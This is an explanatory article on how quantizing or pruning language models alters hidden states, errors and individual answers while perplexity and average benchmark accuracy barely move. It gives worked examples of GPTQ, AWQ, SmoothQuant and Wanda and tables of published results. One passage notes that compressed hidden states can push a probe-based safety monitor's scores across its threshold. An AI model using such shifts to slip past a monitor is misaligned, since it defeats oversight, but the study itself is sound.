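# How compressing a language model can damage its internal representations without lowering its benchmark scores

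## Compression, hidden states and what counts as damage

A large language model predicts text using billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Compression makes those numbers take up less space after training. The two main methods are quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero. A smaller model fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster, so compression is very common, and most people who do it accept the result if it scores about as well as the original on a few standard tests. Those tests cover only the model's outputs. The values a model computes internally can change a good deal while its outputs stay much the same, and some uses of a model depend on those values.

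The original is the full-precision model, usually with 16 bits per weight. The compressed model is the original after quantization or pruning, with no further training unless stated.

### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta used in many compression studies. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 128,000. It then looks up the vector of 4,096 numbers stored for each token.

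The vectors then pass through 32 layers, one after another. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they received:

h(next layer) = h + attention result + feed-forward result

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector h that represents it there. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so an error introduced at layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30, along with its effects on the outputs of the layers in between.

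After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each row produces a score for one possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts the weights so that the right next token gets a high score, but it sets no target for the hidden states. They still come to contain a lot of information, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers can often recover this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states.

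### Fewer bits, fewer weights

Four bits can encode 16 values, so a 4-bit weight must be one of 16 points on a grid. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, the software stores one scale for each group of weights (128 is a common size) and rounds each weight to the closest grid point. If the points are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06. No weight inside the grid's range moves by more than 0.01, but rounding introduces such errors in every group in every layer.

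Three widely used methods, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, do better by running a small text sample, called calibration data, through the model to determine which errors matter. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) rebuilt a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, at three low-bit settings. With the same original weights and mix of bit widths, the model solved none of 164 programming tasks without calibration and between 76 and 113 with a related calibration method.

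The usual shorthand gives the number of bits used for weights and for activations, the intermediate values that the weights multiply. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

Unstructured magnitude pruning, the simplest form of pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, wherever they are in the model. The fraction of weights set to zero is called the sparsity.

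Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are larger, partly because the scales need space and partly because most recipes leave some of the weights unquantized. In Llama-3.1-8B, the input vectors and the output matrix together hold about a billion weights. If those stay at 16 bits, they take 2.1 GB, and the other 7 billion take about 3.6 GB with their scales, for a total of 5.7 GB. Pruning half the weights saves less than half the memory, because a file that leaves out the zeros has to record where they were. With one extra bit per weight to mark the gaps, the same model at 50% sparsity needs about 9 GB.

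*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) lists a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 28 GB in 16-bit form and just under 10 GB in 4-bit form. In the timings it reports, 4-bit weights made generation 1.35 to 2.12 times faster when the hardware handled one text at a time, because most of the time then goes to fetching weights from memory. With 256 texts at once, the gain almost disappeared.

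As of late 2026, the common formats use 8 or 4 bits per number. The 8-bit formats are FP8, which is floating-point, and INT8, which is integer. The 4-bit formats are integer weights, usually produced by GPTQ or AWQ, and two newer floating-point formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. A 4-bit float can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. MXFP4 partly compensates for this coarseness by giving each block of 32 weights its own scale.

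Developers now often publish compressed versions of their own models. The Qwen team has released FP8 and 4-bit GPTQ versions of some of its models, and *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used those official files in its experiments. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) come in FP8, NVFP4 and two formats for personal machines, GGUF and MLX. GGUF is the main format for home use. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) counted more than 200,000 GGUF builds on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also found that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, downloads a 4-bit build by default for the models they checked, so many people are running a compressed copy of a model without realizing it.

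Comparing low-precision weights with a 16-bit "original" makes much less sense for some recent models, because their developers trained them for low precision and intended the low-precision weights as the product. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding most of the weights in the large feed-forward blocks to 4 bits during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding error. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a similar approach for Kimi K2 Thinking, with 4-bit integers. A before-and-after comparison makes sense again when someone compresses such a model further, as *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) does by reducing the activations in the same blocks of a later DeepSeek model from 8 bits to 4.

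### The usual test

The first half of the usual test is perplexity. The tester runs the model over a held-out text, often from Wikipedia, and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

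The second half of the test is average accuracy on benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice ones such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions on many subjects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, summarize each compressed model by only its perplexity and average accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B under AWQ, perplexity is 8.09 and accuracy is 61.60% at 4 bits, compared with 9.91 and 55.50% at 3 bits. At 2 bits the model is broken, with a perplexity of 1.7 million and an accuracy of 22%, so large failures do show up in these scores. Newer releases use harder benchmarks but still average the results. *K2-Horizon* compares its GGUF files with the 16-bit originals by a single mean over seven benchmarks, including competition mathematics.

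A pass depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the average. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on both factual and reasoning tasks, with these scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Full precision | AWQ, W4A16 | GPTQ, W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.38 | 61.22 | 61.36 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.50 | 53.22 | 53.41 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.12 | 79.15 | 79.06 |
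| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 76.80 | 73.31 | 71.57 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 30.20 | 22.00 | 19.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 33.33 | 31.31 | 28.28 |

GPTQ loses about a third of the correct answers on MATH-500, although both methods appear lossless in the first three rows.

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret, though. Kadvani and colleagues give the standard error of a score p on n questions as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That is about 0.4 points for MMLU, 1.2 for GSM8K, 2 for MATH-500 and 3.4 for GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. By that measure, the losses on GSM8K and MATH-500 are probably real, but those on GPQA-Diamond could be due to chance.

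Averaging can also hide changes in individual answers. If the compressed model gets fifty questions wrong that the original got right, and fifty right that the original got wrong, accuracy stays the same. Perplexity has the same weakness, because lower probabilities on some tokens can offset higher ones on others. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy and perplexity are the wrong measures because they track how capable a model is, while users of a compressed model want a drop-in replacement. Testing for that requires measuring how much the compressed model differs from the original.

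The concern that compression can cause damage hidden by a steady average began in image recognition. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image classifiers with versions that had half their weights removed. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 image classes changed significantly more or less than the average. These figures don't carry over to language models, because the paper tested only image classifiers and pruned them during training.

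### When a change is damage

Any difference between the hidden states of the original and compressed models on the same input is a representational change. Compression almost always causes one, so finding one is expected. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and compression replaces W with W + E, where E holds the small errors, the result changes from Wx to Wx + Ex. For Ex to be zero on all ordinary text, the errors would have to cancel exactly every time.

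A change to a model's internal representations counts as representational damage only if it removes or obscures information or computation that some use of the model needs. The same change can therefore be harmless for one use and ruinous for another.

As a toy example, suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, (3, 1). The choice of next token depends only on the first number, and a probe attached to the model depends only on whether the second is positive. If compression turns (3, 1) into (3, −1), the next token stays the same, so every benchmark score does too, but the probe now gives the opposite answer.

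In real models, almost every direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has some effect on the scores. But an effect can be too small to change the answer. If the top token leads the runner-up by 2 points (a lead called the margin), a change that narrows the margin by half a point leaves the same token on top.

It also matters whether compression has removed the information or only changed how it is encoded. Suppose compression flips the sign of the second number for every input. The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the compressed model would work perfectly. If compression instead sets the second number to zero for every input, no new probe can recover the information from that hidden state. Both cases count as damage for someone who has to keep using the old probe, but only the second does for someone who can retrain it.

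Compression damage most obviously harms users whose task no benchmark covers. Singh and colleagues tested one such task, defining rare English words, on 27 models at several levels of GGUF compression. At the lowest precision, about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions it had previously got right. One of them, Granite-4.0-H-1B, defined "dirge" correctly at 16 bits. At 2.6 bits it said that "dirge" is not a recognized English word, yet still used the word in fluent sentences. Perplexity, the usual test, was a poor guide to how many definitions a model would lose. It rose by 47.6% for one model that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% for another that lost only 3.6%, though a rise of that size should have put off any careful user in both cases. At the common 4-bit setting, all the models with at least a billion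 parameters kept their definitions.

Some systems use hidden states directly. A search engine may turn each document into a vector taken from a model's hidden states and look for the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. If the document vectors came from the full-precision model and the query vectors now come from a compressed one, the two sets may no longer be comparable. A safety monitor that uses a probe with a fixed alarm threshold can have a similar problem, because a modest shift in the hidden states can push the scores of harmless requests above the threshold or those of harmful ones below it. MMLU accuracy could stay unchanged in both cases, because the benchmark uses neither the search index nor the probe.

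Compression can also mislead researchers, usually without their noticing. Someone who works out how a full-precision model does a task, and which hidden states carry the intermediate steps, may assume that the compressed version people actually run does it the same way. The largest open models don't fit on most laboratories' hardware, so researchers may also study a compressed copy and assume that the original works the same way. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which looks for hidden computation while a model produces meaningless filler tokens, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to fit the available memory, so strictly speaking its findings are about those copies. The Kimi copy is compressed fairly lightly, since its attention steps stay at 16 bits and only some of the feed-forward blocks are rounded, but the output of those blocks goes into the same hidden states as everything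 else.

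## How GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and magnitude pruning distribute their errors

Every compression method leaves some error in a layer's weights at 4 bits or 50% sparsity. The methods differ in how they distribute that error among the weights and in whether they account for the inputs those weights multiply.

### Rounding each weight on its own

A layer with two weights is enough to show how the four methods differ. Its weights are w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1, and its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 20, so its output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. Quantized weights must be multiples of 0.25, with no upper or lower limit.

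Round-to-nearest (RTN) treats every weight separately:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group, and Δ is the gap between grid points, which is 0.25 in the toy layer. RTN rounds w₁ to 1.0 and w₂ to 0. Each weight changes by 0.1, but the output drops from 2.9 to 1.0 because x₂ multiplies the error in w₂ by 20.

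Inputs this uneven are normal in large language models. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe a few input channels whose values are about 100 times larger than most of the others. A channel is one position in the vector that a layer receives, along with the weights that multiply it. These activation outliers appear in the same channels for every token. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that found the outliers in models of about 6 billion parameters and up, and showed that setting them to zero seriously harmed the model's predictions.

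A rounding error of a given size can matter a hundred times more in one column of weights than in another, but round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization does not account for this difference.

### AWQ: finer rounding where inputs are large

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how much these columns matter by rounding OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits while keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits. The full-precision model had a perplexity of 10.86, and rounding everything raised it to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights gave 22.37, and keeping a random 1% gave 24.23, so weight size was almost useless as a guide to importance.

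Storing a few columns at 16 bits and the rest at 3 is hard to run efficiently on hardware. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) gets a similar effect by multiplying the weights of an important channel by a factor s before rounding and dividing that channel's input by s. These two steps would cancel exactly if the weights weren't rounded. Rounding still moves each scaled weight by up to half a grid step, but dividing the input by s shrinks the resulting error in the output.

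Setting s = 4 for the second channel of the toy layer turns the weight 0.1 into 0.4, which rounds to 0.5, and the input 20 into 5. The output is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so the error falls from 1.9 to 0.6. With s = 8, the output is 2.875, which is almost exact.

A larger factor isn't always better. If a scaled weight becomes the largest in its group, the grid step Δ grows and every other weight in the group is rounded more coarsely. In OPT-6.7B, raising the factor for the most important 1% of channels from 2 to 4 increased perplexity from 11.92 to 12.36 and the share of groups with a changed grid step from 8.2% to 21.2%.

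AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's scaling factor to the channel's average absolute input raised to a power α, tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration data. The calibration data thus determine one average per channel and one α per layer.

### SmoothQuant: rounding the inputs too

AWQ leaves activations at 16 bits. SmoothQuant is for W8A8, which quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits. Outliers cause a different problem there, because the largest activation sets the spacing between levels for all the others. With 256 levels and an outlier 100 times larger than its neighbours, an ordinary channel has only two or three levels left.

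Xiao and colleagues found that OPT-66B's average accuracy on four tasks fell from 69.5% at 16 bits to 32.9% with 8-bit activations and one step size per token. With a separate step size for each channel, it was 69.4%. But fast integer hardware can't use a separate step size for each input channel, because the multiplication sums over those channels before any scaling can happen.

SmoothQuant gets around this with the same algebra as AWQ. It divides each input channel j by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it:

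s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1 − α)

Xiao and colleagues set α to 0.5 for the OPT and BLOOM model families, which makes the largest input and the largest weight in each channel equal. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has far more outliers, to shift more of the quantization difficulty to the weights. They estimated the largest inputs from 512 calibration sentences. The software folds the division into the preceding layer's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

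The toy input (1, 20) shows the effect, if the grid for inputs has a signed 4-bit range so that the loss is visible. The grid step is the largest input divided by 7:

| | Inputs before rounding | Step | Inputs after rounding | Output with unrounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 and 20 | 2.86 | 0 and 20 | 2.00 |
| SmoothQuant, α = 0.5 | 0.95 and 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.01 and 1.41 | 2.96 |

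Without rescaling, the layer's input loses all the information in x₁, however precise the weights are. With rescaling, it keeps x₁ with a small error. If we also round the scaled weights, 0.95 and 1.41, to the same grid, the output is 3.02, still close to 2.9.

### Deleting weights

Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity removes w₂, the smaller weight, and the output falls to 0.9. Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2025) point out in *AWP* that magnitude pruning finds the matrix closest to the original weight matrix W among all those with the required number of zeros. But a matrix's closeness to W is a poor guide to how close its output will be to WX, the layer's original output on data X.

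Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, changes only the score that decides which weights go. It multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of its input, measured over the calibration data:

score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Wanda then compares the weights within each row, which all feed the same output, and removes those with the lowest scores. In the toy layer, w₁ scores 0.9 and w₂ scores 2, so Wanda removes w₁ and the output becomes 2.0. This is still well off, but the error is less than half that of magnitude pruning.

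In real models the gap is much larger. Sun and colleagues report these perplexities on Wikipedia text for the Llama-2 models, and *AWP* repeats the magnitude-pruning figures for the two smaller ones:

| Model | Uncompressed | Magnitude, 50% | Magnitude, 60% | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | about 4,000 | 6.42 | 9.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 11.23 | 5.56 | 7.75 |
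| Llama-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 8.21 | 3.98 | 4.98 |

Magnitude pruning triples the 7B model's perplexity at 50% sparsity, and the model collapses at 60%. The two larger models get worse at 60% but don't collapse. Other models collapse at much lower sparsity. OPT-13B's perplexity rises from 14.45 at 10% sparsity to about 9,000 at 20%. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm magnitude pruning has done.

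One of Sun and colleagues' experiments on the first-generation LLaMA-7B supports the explanation based on uneven inputs. Pruning half of each layer's weights by magnitude gave a perplexity of 17.29, while removing the smallest half of the weights within each input channel gave 8.86. All the weights in a channel multiply the same input, so the smallest weight in that channel contributes least. Most of the harm seems to come from comparing weights across channels with very different inputs. Wanda also fails at extreme sparsity, however, raising Llama-2-7B's perplexity to about 5,000 when 80% of the weights are removed.

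### GPTQ: making errors cancel

AWQ and Wanda measure how large each input is, but they ignore how inputs vary together. Liu and colleagues make this precise. The squared output error on the calibration data depends on the matrix C = XXᵀ, whose diagonal holds the size of each input and whose other entries record which inputs rise and fall together. For a row with weight errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error is

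C₁₁e₁² + C₂₂e₂² + 2C₁₂e₁e₂

With the toy input (1, 20), the squared output error is e₁² + 400e₂² + 40e₁e₂. AWQ's averages and Wanda's scores approximate this by keeping only the squared terms. The last term is negative when e₁ and e₂ have opposite signs, so a second error can cancel part of the first.

GPTQ makes use of that term. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, start from the same goal, which is to find quantized weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖² for each layer, and they work through the layer one column at a time:

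1. Run the calibration data through the model, collect the layer's inputs X and compute H = 2XXᵀ, known as the Hessian.
2. Round one column of weights to the grid.
3. Adjust all the columns that are still unrounded so that they make up for the error as well as possible.
4. Move to the next column, and repeat until none remain.

If the weight just rounded is w_q, the adjustment in step 3 is

δ = − (w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

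The fraction measures the rounding error, and the column of the inverse Hessian spreads that error over the remaining weights according to how well their inputs can substitute for the rounded weight's input.

If GPTQ rounds w₂ first in the toy layer, w₂ goes from 0.1 to 0, which lowers the output by 2.0. Since x₁ is 1, w₁ has to grow by 2.0 to compensate. It becomes 2.9 and rounds to 3.0, so the output is 3.0 and the error is 0.1. In the formula above, the weight errors are 2.1 and −0.1, and the sum is 4.41 + 4 − 8.4 = 0.01. GPTQ has moved w₁ by 2.1, to more than three times its original value, but the output is closer to the original 2.9 than it was with RTN, pruning or AWQ at s = 4.

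In the real algorithm, Frantar and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of H, 1% of its average, to keep the inverse stable. This damping also limits how far GPTQ can move a weight. In this example, w₁ grows by only 0.67 and ends at 1.5. The result also depends on the order in which GPTQ quantizes the weights. If it quantizes w₁ first, w₁ rounds to 1.0, the correction to w₂ is a negligible −0.005, and the output is 1.0, no better than RTN.

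Frantar and colleagues found that the order in which GPTQ quantizes columns usually made little difference in large layers. They use one fixed order for every row, so GPTQ computes the inverse only once per layer, and models with 175 billion parameters take about four hours on one GPU. But order clearly mattered in the results Lin and colleagues report for LLaMA-7B at 3 bits. GPTQ had a perplexity of 8.81 in its default order and 6.53 with reordered columns, compared with 7.01 for RTN. The usual reordering starts with the columns that have the largest inputs, as the toy calculation did.

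GPTQ's error also has a guaranteed limit. Choosing grid points so that ŴX is as close as possible to WX is an old problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points that may be skewed. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) and *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) both prove that GPTQ is the same procedure as one that László Babai published for that problem in 1986. The error limit for Babai's method therefore applies to GPTQ, as long as no weight falls outside the grid's range. For the toy layer with w₂ first, the limit is 0.125 and the actual error is 0.1. With w₁ first, the limit is 2.5 and the actual error is 1.9.

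### Inputs outside the calibration data

That guarantee covers only the inputs in X. Suppose the toy layer, with its weights already compressed, receives (1, 0) instead. The correct output is now 0.9:

| Method | Weights in effect | Output for (1, 20), correct 2.9 | Output for (1, 0), correct 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AWQ, s = 4 | 1.0 and 0.125 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| GPTQ, w₂ first | 3.0 and 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
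| Magnitude pruning | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wanda | 0 and 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

A method with a low error on the calibration data can have a large error on other inputs. Of the five methods here, GPTQ had the smallest error on the calibration input and has the largest on the new one. Its increase to w₁ relied on x₂ being 20 times x₁, and nothing cancels that increase when the ratio changes. Magnitude pruning had the largest error on the calibration input but happens to have none on the new one.

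The toy example is extreme because it has only one calibration input. Adding (1, 0) to the calibration data would make GPTQ set w₁ to 2.0, with errors of 0.9 and 1.1 on the two inputs. Real calibration sets often have 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, for layers with a few thousand input channels, so hardly any direction goes completely unused. But GPTQ minimizes an error summed over tokens, so a pattern of inputs that occurs in only three of them has almost no influence on the rounding unless its values are very large.

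Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, using medical abstracts from PubMed and company emails from the Enron archive. When they calibrated on one kind of text and tested on the other, GPTQ's perplexity was 2.3 higher on the abstracts and 4.9 higher on the emails than when they used the same kind for both. For AWQ, the increases were 0.6 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues were promoting AWQ over GPTQ, but the result is consistent with the algebra, since AWQ takes much less detail from the calibration data.

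The choice of calibration data has little effect on average accuracy at 4 bits. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) compared several kinds of calibration data, including random tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on average before compression. AWQ scored 66.9% with web text and 66.0% with random tokens, and GPTQ scored 65.7% with random tokens. The choice mattered much more for pruning two of every four weights. SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights in the same way as GPTQ, scored 54.8% with web text, 52.6% with Wikipedia and 47.3% with random tokens.

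An average over general tasks may be the wrong place to look, though, because the toy layer suggests that the damage falls on inputs unlike the calibration text. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B with six methods and tested it on financial tasks, some of which ask for a label and some for an answer that mostly requires calculation. They calibrated first on Wikipedia text and then on FinMix, a mixture of financial task examples of the same total length. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column is the part of the numerical loss that FinMix won back:

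| Method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions | Regained with FinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.22 | | | |
| RTN, W4A16 | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 | uses no data |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| AWQ, W4A16 | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 | 8.6 |
| Wanda, four of every eight | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 | 8.1 |

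GPTQ has lower perplexity than RTN and AWQ, but the test text is similar in kind to its calibration text. On numerical questions it does no better than RTN, which uses no calibration data. We would expect these results if GPTQ reduced the error on encyclopedia prose but left it about as large on arithmetic over tables. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but say the comparison can't prove it. GPTQ lost 5.5 points on numerical questions with Llama but only 2.3 with Qwen3-8B, so part of the larger loss may be specific to Llama.

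The evidence that calibration data matters is stronger for pruning. Ye and colleagues drew the Wikipedia sample three separate times, and FinMix beat Wikipedia text in all 36 comparisons. Switching to general web text gave no consistent gain. FinMix differs from Wikipedia text in both content and format, so it isn't clear which helped. They also report a correlation of 0.74 between the damage a method does and the amount that better data restores. Some of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the score under Wikipedia calibration, so a score that is low by chance raises both. But chance could hardly account for gains of 8 points.

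These results don't establish which quantization method is best, and the answer also depends on what researchers measure. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found that another 4-bit method, AutoRound, preserved accuracy better than GPTQ and AWQ but was often worse at keeping the model's reasoning in the requested language.

### How errors build up across layers

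So far each layer has received the correct input. In a compressed model only the first one does, and every later layer works on hidden states that already contain errors. *ApiQ* (2024) writes out the simplest case, two linear layers in a row. If the input is X₀ and compression subtracts δW₀ and δW₁ from the two weight matrices, the final output is off by

X₀W₀ δW₁ + X₀ δW₀ W₁ − X₀ δW₀ δW₁

The left term is the error the second layer would make on a correct input. The middle term is the first layer's error after passing through the second layer's weights, and the last term is usually small.

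*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case limit on how much an error can grow by the end of a transformer, where each layer adds its result to the hidden state. Suppose a difference in layer m's input changes the layer's result by at most K_m times that difference. Then an error introduced at layer l can grow by at most the product of (1 + K_m) over all later layers. If K_m is 0.1 in each of 31 later layers, the limit is about 19 times the original error. If K_m is 1 in each, it is more than two billion times.

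Real errors grow much more slowly than that. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) describes an experiment on OPT-2.7B that quantized one layer at a time and kept the others at full precision. Large errors from early layers stayed about the same size relative to the correct outputs all the way through the model.

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) suggests that error grows slowly across layers because the error each layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one has length 1. If they are at right angles, the total is 3.16. If the new one points slightly backwards, with a cosine of −0.2, the total is 2.97, slightly less than the inherited error. The paper also compares trained models with randomly initialized ones. Rounding causes almost exactly the same amount of weight error in both,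 but the slow growth comes largely from training. The closeness of the quantized weights to the originals therefore only partly explains why quantization works. The pattern held in several model families, including Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3.

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the error each layer adds from the factor by which it multiplies the error it receives. In small Qwen3 models, the middle layers keep amplifying the error. In larger ones, most layers keep it about the same size or shrink it slightly, apart from a few isolated peaks in amplification, and the layers also add less error. This fits the common experience that large models tolerate compression better.

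*LoopQuant* (2026) studies looped transformers, which send the hidden state through the same stack of layers several times. When standard methods quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, errors built up over the passes, with regular spikes. The original and compressed models received identical text, so the growth came from the hidden states rather than from differences in wording.

Some methods partly correct for error inherited from earlier layers. Sequential versions of GPTQ, like Wanda, compress the model from front to back and calibrate each layer on inputs from the layers already compressed, so its weights fit the inputs it will receive in the compressed model. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* shows that this absorbs the linear part of the drift into the layer's calibration target. It can't recover lost information, because if the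 earlier layers produce identical outputs for two different inputs, no choice of later weights can separate them.

### What the formulas predict about hidden states

SmoothQuant at W8A8 should disturb hidden states least, mainly because an 8-bit grid has 16 times as many levels as a 4-bit one. GPTQ's hidden states should stay closer to the original model's on text that resembles the calibration data than on other text. AWQ should protect information in channels with large inputs, while other channels get ordinary rounding error, or slightly more where rescaling has widened the grid. Magnitude pruning should do the most damage where small weights multiply large inputs, and the damage may increase suddenly as sparsity rises.

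We can't tell from the formulas which information survives. GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda are all designed to keep a layer's output close to the original, and they weight errors in all coordinates of that output equally. But later parts of the model rely on some coordinates more than others, as does a probe. In the earlier example of the hidden state (3, 1), an error of (0, −2) reversed the probe's answer. An error of (2, 0) would have left the answer unchanged, but the objective treats the two errors as equally bad because both have length 2.

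The direction of an error also matters for the model's own answers. Ignoring the final rescaling, an error δ in the last hidden state changes the gap between two candidate tokens' scores by (u_a − u_b) · δ, where u_a and u_b are the tokens' rows in the output matrix. A large error at right angles to u_a − u_b doesn't affect the choice between the tokens, but a small error in the wrong direction can reverse it if their scores were already close.

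## Counting changed answers instead of average accuracy

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After compression it again gets 700 right, but 50 of its old right answers are now wrong, and 50 of its old wrong answers are now right:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model right | 650 | 50 |
| Full-precision model wrong | 50 | 250 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, although 10% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. Researchers call such a switch a flip.

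The usual statistical test for two sets of results on the same questions, McNemar's test, finds nothing here either. It ignores the 900 questions on which the models agree and compares the number of losses, b, with the number of gains, c:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

With 50 losses and 50 gains, the test statistic is 0, because the test detects only a net change. With 60 losses and 40 gains, it would be 4, just enough to be significant at the 5% level.

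The test works very well for finding a net loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) adapts it to compressed models. If compression leaves accuracy the same, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the chance of at least 60 losses in 100 flips is the same as the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 coin tosses, which is 2.8%. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of about 2 points, and the 2-point drop would be dismissed as chance. Pairing the answers cuts the standard error to 1 point. In one of the paper's experiments, quantizing the attention in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points, but the probability of a drop that large happening by chance was below 1 in 50,000.

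### Flips at nearly equal accuracy

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a test for compressed language models in 2024. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because two wrong free-form answers rarely match word for word. Including these changes would raise the flip rate on MMLU by 43%, for example from 10% to about 14%.

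The study tested chat versions of Llama-2 and Yi, from 6 to 70 billion parameters, with six quantization schemes on seven tasks. According to its summary, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. Harder tasks had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Pruning showed the same pattern. As Wanda removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but flips rose steadily.

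In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) quantized Qwen3-0.6B with round-to-nearest and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and the 6-bit copy 49.8%, but they chose different options on 15.8% of the questions. This count includes changes from one wrong option to another. The damage did show up in accuracy at 4 bits, where the score fell to 36.8%.

It seems odd that gains should nearly match losses. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer on a four-option question has three places to go and only one of them is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the top two options, here measured in probability. Answers with small margins change most easily, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. Their figures for MMLU, with GPTQ at W4A16, fit this well:

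| Chat model | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 6.1% | 14.4% |
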